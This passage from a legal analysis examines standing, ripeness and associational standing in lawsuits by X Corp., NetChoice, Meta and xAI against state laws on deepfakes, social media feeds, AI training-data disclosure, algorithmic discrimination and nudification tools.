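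Section 609.771 imposes no duties specific to platforms. Like anyone else, X would violate it only by disseminating a deepfake knowingly or recklessly and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Provinzino found neither state of mind in X's pleadings. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2025), quotes her observations that X had not shown it had ever received a report of a deepfake and that it was "agnostic" about its users' motives. X had said that it was largely uninvolved and that users corrected misleading videos through comments and Community Notes. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the pleadings showed no specific intent.

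A plaintiff can show that an outright ban arguably proscribes their plans by describing the act they plan, but if a law bans the act only when it is done for a particular purpose, the plaintiff must arguably have that purpose too. The intent requirement in section 609.771 was no obstacle for Kohls and Franson, because people who post political videos usually hope to influence voters. A company like X, which carries everyone's posts, usually has no such aim for any of them, so the requirement makes it hard to convict X and also hard for X to challenge the law in advance.

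X could reply that the advocacy group in *Driehaus* did not have to admit to a guilty state of mind. A prosecutor might infer intent from X's refusal to remove a deepfake that users had reported, especially one that Musk had shared. But the group had already faced a proceeding, and it certainly planned to make the statements in question. X's lawyer conceded that the company's own account of its conduct lacked a necessary element of the offence, so the court had little basis for finding that conduct even arguably illegal.

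X could probably add the missing allegation of knowledge. It told the Ninth Circuit that it received about 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, and some of them presumably concerned deepfakes. The missing allegation of intent would be harder to add, because X would have to say that it distributes deepfakes to sway elections, or at least that officials could plausibly think it does.

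Provinzino's ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim, which the July order had paused. The Eighth Circuit has since decided Kohls's appeal, so the original reason for the pause no longer applies. X will need standing for that claim too, and if it relies on the threat of prosecution, it will face the same intent requirement.

### Suing on behalf of members

Companies can also leave a lawsuit to their trade association. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, regularly sues states on its members' behalf, and the law calls its ability to do so associational standing. The test comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), in which a Washington agency represented apple growers against a North Carolina labelling law. An association must show that:

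- its members would have standing to sue on their own;
- the interest it seeks to protect is germane to its purpose;
- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

Article III requires the members to have standing. The rule about their participation is "prudential", meaning judges adopted it for practical reasons. The apple growers' case satisfied that requirement because the same labelling rule affected all the growers and one order could lift it for everyone.

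It did cause trouble for NetChoice's challenge to California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. SB 976 regulates recommendation systems, not generative AI. Platforms need a parent's consent to show a user they know is a minor a feed that selects posts using data about that user. The law also bars notifications to minors overnight and during school hours, hides the number of likes on posts in their feeds, and makes their accounts private by default. From January 1, 2027, platforms must treat every user as a minor unless they have reasonably determined that the user is an adult. The attorney general must define what a reasonable determination involves.

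NetChoice sued on November 12, 2024, seven weeks before the first restrictions took effect. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the limits on notifications and a duty to publish statistics about minors. He left the feed restrictions in force, and he held that NetChoice lacked associational standing to argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to its members.

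The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision on September 9, 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) explained that the First Amendment protects a feed only if it is expressive, which depends on how the algorithm works. An algorithm that carries out human editorial choices is likely to be expressive, while one that merely gives users what their past behaviour suggests they want probably isn't. NetChoice had named six platforms that the law might cover and supplied declarations about how three of them work (YouTube, Facebook and Instagram). The court therefore thought it reasonable to require the members themselves to take part.

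NetChoice challenged this holding in its petition for rehearing. It had a fair point, because an association can often prove facts about its members with their sworn statements, and every member wanted the same remedy. But the Ninth Circuit reviewed Davila's decision only for abuse of discretion, and NetChoice had offered no sworn statements for half the platforms it named. An association with fuller evidence could still persuade another trial judge.

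NetChoice had more success with the rule on like counts. The Ninth Circuit found that rule probably unconstitutional as applied to NetChoice's members and raised no objection to the association's standing. A ban on displaying a number restricts the same message on every platform, so a judge can assess it without studying any platform's algorithm.

The challenge to the age-assurance rules failed because it was not ripe. Davila thought NetChoice's members faced a sufficient threat, since they planned not to check ages and California was already suing Meta over alleged harms to minors. But he considered the dispute premature on prudential grounds, because the regulations might require photo identification or might let platforms estimate age in the background from data they already hold, which would deter far fewer adults.

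The Ninth Circuit went further and found no imminent injury. The court reasoned that without regulations, nobody could tell what conduct the law would prohibit, so NetChoice could not satisfy *Driehaus*. Any money that members spent preparing was spent by choice. This reasoning avoids the prudential grounds that the Supreme Court had questioned in *Driehaus*. Davila had accepted that the claim could ripen as the deadline approached, even if the regulations were late.

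### Moody and the burden of a facial challenge

NetChoice also argued that the feed restrictions were invalid on their face. A facial claim does not depend on each member's facts, but in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court had made such claims much harder to win. NetChoice and another trade association had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate content. The majority did not question their standing, but it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full scope.

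Under *Moody*, a court first works out which companies and activities a law regulates, then decides which of the law's applications violate the First Amendment. A facial challenge succeeds only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A law that covered a hundred similar services and violated the rights of five would probably survive a facial challenge, although each of the five could win its own case.

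In 2023 a federal judge blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's privacy online, after NetChoice brought a purely facial challenge. The Ninth Circuit vacated most of that injunction in 2024, soon after *Moody*, because the judge had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. The court upheld the part that blocked a duty to report on risks to children, since that duty raised the same First Amendment problem for every business. When the case returned to the trial court, NetChoice added as-applied versions of all its claims, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

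In the SB 976 case, NetChoice's facial claim failed for lack of evidence about feeds across the internet. Its as-applied claim also failed, for lack of evidence and participation from its own members. An association is useful to companies partly because it spares them the cost and publicity of suing a state, and the ruling removed much of that advantage.

Meta, TikTok and Google responded with their own suits. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed on November 13, Meta explained that it was suing because the Ninth Circuit had ruled its individual participation necessary. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Davila (2026) considered the companies' feed claims but refused on August 5 to block the feed restrictions. He concluded that the ranking systems carry no expressive message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose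 as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*. The companies appealed and asked him to suspend the restrictions in the meantime. He refused, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm from complying, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

Trade associations do better with claims that depend on what a law requires. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged the requirement in Texas's H.B. 18 that platforms monitor and filter content for minors, and the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 preempts it. In the same decision, the court held that a separate group of plaintiffs, led by a student organisation, had no standing to challenge the requirement. A judge can decide whether a law treats platforms as publishers from the duties it imposes, with little need for evidence about each platform's algorithm.

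NetChoice continued to sue in late 2026, but over social media laws. In October it challenged a California law on warning labels (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*), and on November 13 it sued over a similar New York law (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Later that month, Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reported suits over children's online safety laws in New York and Vermont. NetChoice appears not to have challenged a chatbot law or any other statute on generative AI in 2026, so no court has applied the *Hunt* test to it in that setting. An association would probably be well placed to challenge a law requiring a warning on every chatbot, because the law would force the same words on each member. But a claim that a law restricts what a company expresses through its model could require each developer to explain in court how it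 shapes the model's answers.

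## xAI's suits against California, Colorado and Minnesota

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, has gone to court in its own name instead of relying on a trade association. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it sued over a California rule on disclosing training data, a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and a Minnesota ban on tools that undress people in photographs. No judge appears to have dismissed any of the three suits for lack of standing. But no trial judge has given xAI an injunction that the state opposed, either.

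### California's training data summaries

AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued Attorney General Bonta three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

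AB 2013 sets no penalty for breaking its disclosure rule. Bonta could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. xAI's standing partly depends on that possibility. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who objected to the federal requirement to buy health insurance lacked standing, because Congress had cut the penalty to zero and nobody could enforce the requirement against them.

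An enforceable disclosure rule can injure a company that is never prosecuted, because complying causes the harm. If a company publishes a trade secret to comply, it can't make the information secret again, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation when it discloses them. Compelled speech is a separate injury, because a company can object to being made to publish a statement even if every fact in it is already known. xAI made both arguments and also called the law too vague to follow.

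Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because he thought it was unlikely to win on any of these claims. He accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they differed much in size from its competitors', or that it cleaned its data in an unusual way. On compelled speech, he reasoned that the law requires developers to disclose facts about datasets and does not make them express an opinion. He also rejected xAI's suggestion that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries.

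xAI's difficulty was partly one of proof. To show that a summary would reveal a secret, a company has to describe the secret with some precision, and it understandably hesitates to do that in a public complaint. Courts do let parties file sensitive evidence under seal, though, so the difficulty excuses less than it first seems to. The phrase "high-level summary" also works against xAI, since a developer can be fairly general and still comply. An order from California demanding more detail than xAI had posted would give the company a much more concrete injury.

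xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which appears not to have ruled. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

### Colorado's law on high-risk systems

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give their customers documentation, publish a statement on how they managed the risk, and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature had already postponed the law once, to June 30, 2026.

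xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 82 days before that date. It argued that the law would force it to alter Grok's answers to fit Colorado's views on discrimination, which would violate the First Amendment. A developer that expects to redesign a product before a deadline suffers a present injury if the law really applies to it, and xAI might have struggled on that last point. The statute exempted chatbots that give people information under a policy against discriminatory content, unless someone used them for important decisions. So xAI would have had to show that customers use Grok to screen job applicants, for example, or that it planned to sell Grok for such work.

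The court never had to decide this. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law while xAI's request for an injunction was pending, and Judge Cyrus Chung made that agreement an order on April 27. According to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the order barred enforcement over any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on the request. Had the order only paused enforcement, Attorney General Phil Weiser could later have penalised xAI for what it did during the pause.

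A standstill of this kind removes the urgency from a case but does not end it. xAI still faced the same law, and Colorado had promised only to delay enforcing it. The law firm Proskauer advised employers to keep preparing for June 30 while they watched the litigation.

In May the legislature replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, so the old duties never came into force. Plaintiffs need standing when they sue and a live dispute until the case ends. A repeal usually makes a case moot because it leaves nothing for a court to remedy. Courts trust legislatures more than they trust defendants who stop an unlawful practice just to escape a ruling and could easily resume it, because legislatures rarely repeal a statute in order to pass it again. The Supreme Court took that view in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), after the city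 and state changed the gun rules that the plaintiffs had challenged.

A suit can continue after a law is repealed if the replacement harms the plaintiff in the same basic way. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court let contractors continue their suit after the city replaced a programme that reserved contracts for minority-owned firms with a similar one. Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, seems too different for xAI to rely on that case for its main claim. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies mostly on notices, records and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. xAI could still attack those requirements as compelled speech, as it did in California, but it would need to amend its complaint and show that the new law arguably covers Grok. If important details depend on rules that Colorado has yet to write,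 xAI might also face the ripeness problem that defeated NetChoice's challenge to California's age checks.

### The Justice Department's place in the case

The federal government joined the Colorado suit on April 24 with its own complaint. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the complaint alleged that SB 24-205 violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex, religion and other characteristics. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon objected to laws that make companies put "woke DEI ideology" into their products.

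Weiser could not have fined the United States under SB 24-205, so the Justice Department cannot use the credible-threat test to establish standing. The federal government usually relies on its sovereign interest in seeing federal law obeyed, and the Supreme Court has accepted harm to that interest as an injury. That interest supports a claim that a state law conflicts with a federal statute more easily than it supports an equal protection claim, because the right to equal protection belongs to individuals. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the Third Circuit held that the federal government could not sue over Fourteenth Amendment violations unless Congress had authorised it.

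The Civil Rights Act of 1964, however, allows the US attorney general to join a private suit that seeks relief from discrimination under the Equal Protection Clause, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. A private plaintiff has to sue first, which may help explain why the department joined xAI instead of suing Colorado by itself. An intervenor that wants the same relief as the plaintiff can rely on the plaintiff's standing, but the Supreme Court held in *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017) that an intervenor seeking additional relief must show its own. The Colorado claim would not have continued after the repeal even with the government as a party, because the government was challenging the same statute as xAI.

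In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones by March 11, 2026. According to Proskauer, the Colorado intervention was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down. The intervention may have been the Task Force's work, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department did not mention the Task Force in its announcement. Its complaint also did not raise effects on interstate commerce, one of the grounds the president had suggested. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list.

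The Justice Department did less in Minnesota, where it filed a statement of interest on August 18. Such a statement lets the government give its views without becoming a party, so it doesn't require standing. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether the judge should issue an injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

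### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to "nudify" images. To nudify is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person depicted. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, such as conventional photo editors. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $500,000 each, and victims can sue for damages. xAI reads the law as making a company liable even if it did not know about an image and had tried to prevent it.

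Only one of 198 legislators voted against the bill. Witnesses for the bill included three women who had all trusted the same man as a friend. He had used their photographs to make pornographic images of them, and he had done the same to dozens of others. One of the three, Megan Hurley, told legislators that she had missed two months of work and gone into debt.

The governor signed the bill on May 7, 2026. xAI sued Attorney General Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and asked for emergency relief on July 29. According to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it wanted a preliminary injunction by July 31 or, if Minnesota would not disclaim enforcement, a temporary restraining order, which would briefly block the law while a judge considered an injunction. Disclaiming enforcement would have given xAI a reprieve like the one it had in Colorado, but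 it would also have weakened xAI's claim that it faced a credible threat of enforcement.

Minnesota made no such promise. Judge Donovan Frank asked the two sides to negotiate a pause so that he could hear the motion on a normal schedule, but they could not agree. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on July 31, denied the restraining order and set a hearing for August 19. Frank wrote that a delay of almost three months suggested the harm was "not immediate", and cited the trial court's ruling on Mary Franson's delay.

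The judge refused the preliminary injunction on September 4 and left the constitutional questions for later. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that xAI's slowness "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that he then declined to block the law during xAI's appeal, for the same reasons.

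Ellison's lawyers had given Frank a useful comparison in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Minnesota had also banned prediction markets that session, in a law due to take effect on the same day as the one xAI challenged. Opponents of that ban filed three suits between May 19 and June 3, the first a week before the governor signed the bill, and a judge ruled before August 1. xAI could have done the same. It had waited far longer after enactment in Colorado, almost 23 months, but the delay did not hurt its case there because the state agreed to a standstill and no judge had to decide whether the harm was urgent.

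By the time Frank ruled, xAI had changed Grok's image tools for people in Minnesota. MPR News (2026) reported that the company had told the court it would suspend features there for fear of fines. Withdrawing a product because of a law is good evidence for standing, since it shows that the law is deterring the company. It helped xAI less in seeking an injunction. The state argued that xAI could switch off only the offending feature, that any loss was a modest sum of money, and that the company's only evidence was one declaration and a copy of its policy. xAI could answer that a loss of expression is more than a loss of money, but that answer depends on whether the expression belongs to xAI.

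### Whose speech Grok's images are

Minnesota moved to dismiss the whole case on August 19. It argued that xAI has no standing to assert its users' rights and no First Amendment interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). The court put the motion on hold on September 1.

The state does not seriously dispute that a $500,000 penalty would injure xAI. Its brief focuses on the other conditions for suing on someone else's behalf, which are a close relationship with that person and some obstacle that keeps the person from suing. The state argues that xAI's users could sue for themselves and that xAI lacks a close relationship with them. xAI forbids users to nudify real people, suspends those who try, and has sued at least one user.

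xAI relies on the overbreadth doctrine, which allows a plaintiff to attack a law because it restricts a great deal of other people's protected speech. The state replies that even under this doctrine a plaintiff's interests must match those of the people it speaks for. Older cases favour xAI on the general point. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it barred her from serving. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers* (1988), booksellers could assert the rights of their customers. The difference is that those sellers wanted to make the sales, while xAI says it doesn't want to supply the nude images.

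Whether xAI intends to do anything that the law arguably bars depends on how much the ban covers. xAI denies any wish to help people make nude or sexualised pictures without consent, but contends that the ban covers much more. The definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the "breast of a human being", which xAI argues could take in shirtless men, people in swimwear and political satire. One of its examples, described in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, shows the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI's interests do match those of users who want pictures like that.

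The state's brief partly supports this reading. In it, the state says the law applies if software takes a photograph of a fully clothed person and shows them in a Speedo. The state also says satire depicting a politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable if the creator doesn't use an automatic tool, which suggests that the same picture made with Grok might be illegal. But a few lines later, it says the law exempts all parody because nobody would mistake parody for fact. A company that offers a general image tool could reasonably worry about which of these statements a future attorney general would follow, so the law arguably covers more than the images xAI forbids.

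xAI also has a second argument, based on its mistakes. If the company is liable for every image that slips past its safeguards, it faces penalties for conduct it is trying to prevent, much like the farm workers in *Babbitt*. HF 1606, on xAI's reading, also lacks the intent requirement that defeated X Corp., so xAI's good intentions do not put it out of danger.

This second argument does more to show that xAI risks a penalty than that it has a constitutional interest, because xAI can't claim a right to produce images that it forbids and that the First Amendment may not protect. The state's objection is a good one, and xAI's own wording strengthens it. In Colorado xAI treated Grok's answers as speech that the state was trying to control, but its Minnesota complaint calls the pictures "images and videos that users create", and Minnesota quotes that phrase to argue that xAI supplies a tool and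 says nothing itself. xAI would do better to show what choices its engineers make about how Grok draws people. Failing that, its best route is the satire examples, and it needs only plausible allegations about them to survive the motion to dismiss. Winning the case would be harder, because in a facial challenge the protected images must outweigh child sexual abuse material and the other images that the state may plainly ban.

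### The Eighth Circuit's order of October 2

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that Frank had refused. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court put the law on hold during the appeal, in which xAI disputes that it sued too late. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

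Judges deciding such a request usually consider the likely outcome, the harm to each side and the public interest, so the panel probably disagreed with Frank about something. It may have thought three months was a reasonable time to prepare a suit, or found xAI's First Amendment claim persuasive. It did not say that xAI has standing, and the Supreme Court has held that when judges act without discussing their jurisdiction, their action sets no precedent on jurisdiction. Frank or the Eighth Circuit could still dismiss the case for lack of standing.

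The protection may be narrow. xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI, and because Ellison is the only defendant, the order probably does not bind a victim who sues for damages. Relying on a temporary order is also risky, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether a state may punish conduct that took place under an injunction if a higher court later lifts it. Justices Stevens and Marshall disagreed on that question in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). The Colorado order addressed this risk by covering violations that occurred while it was in force. If xAI restores the missing features in Minnesota and then loses, it may have to argue that the October order protected it from penalties as well as from immediate enforcement. The Eighth Circuit appears not to have decided the appeal yet.
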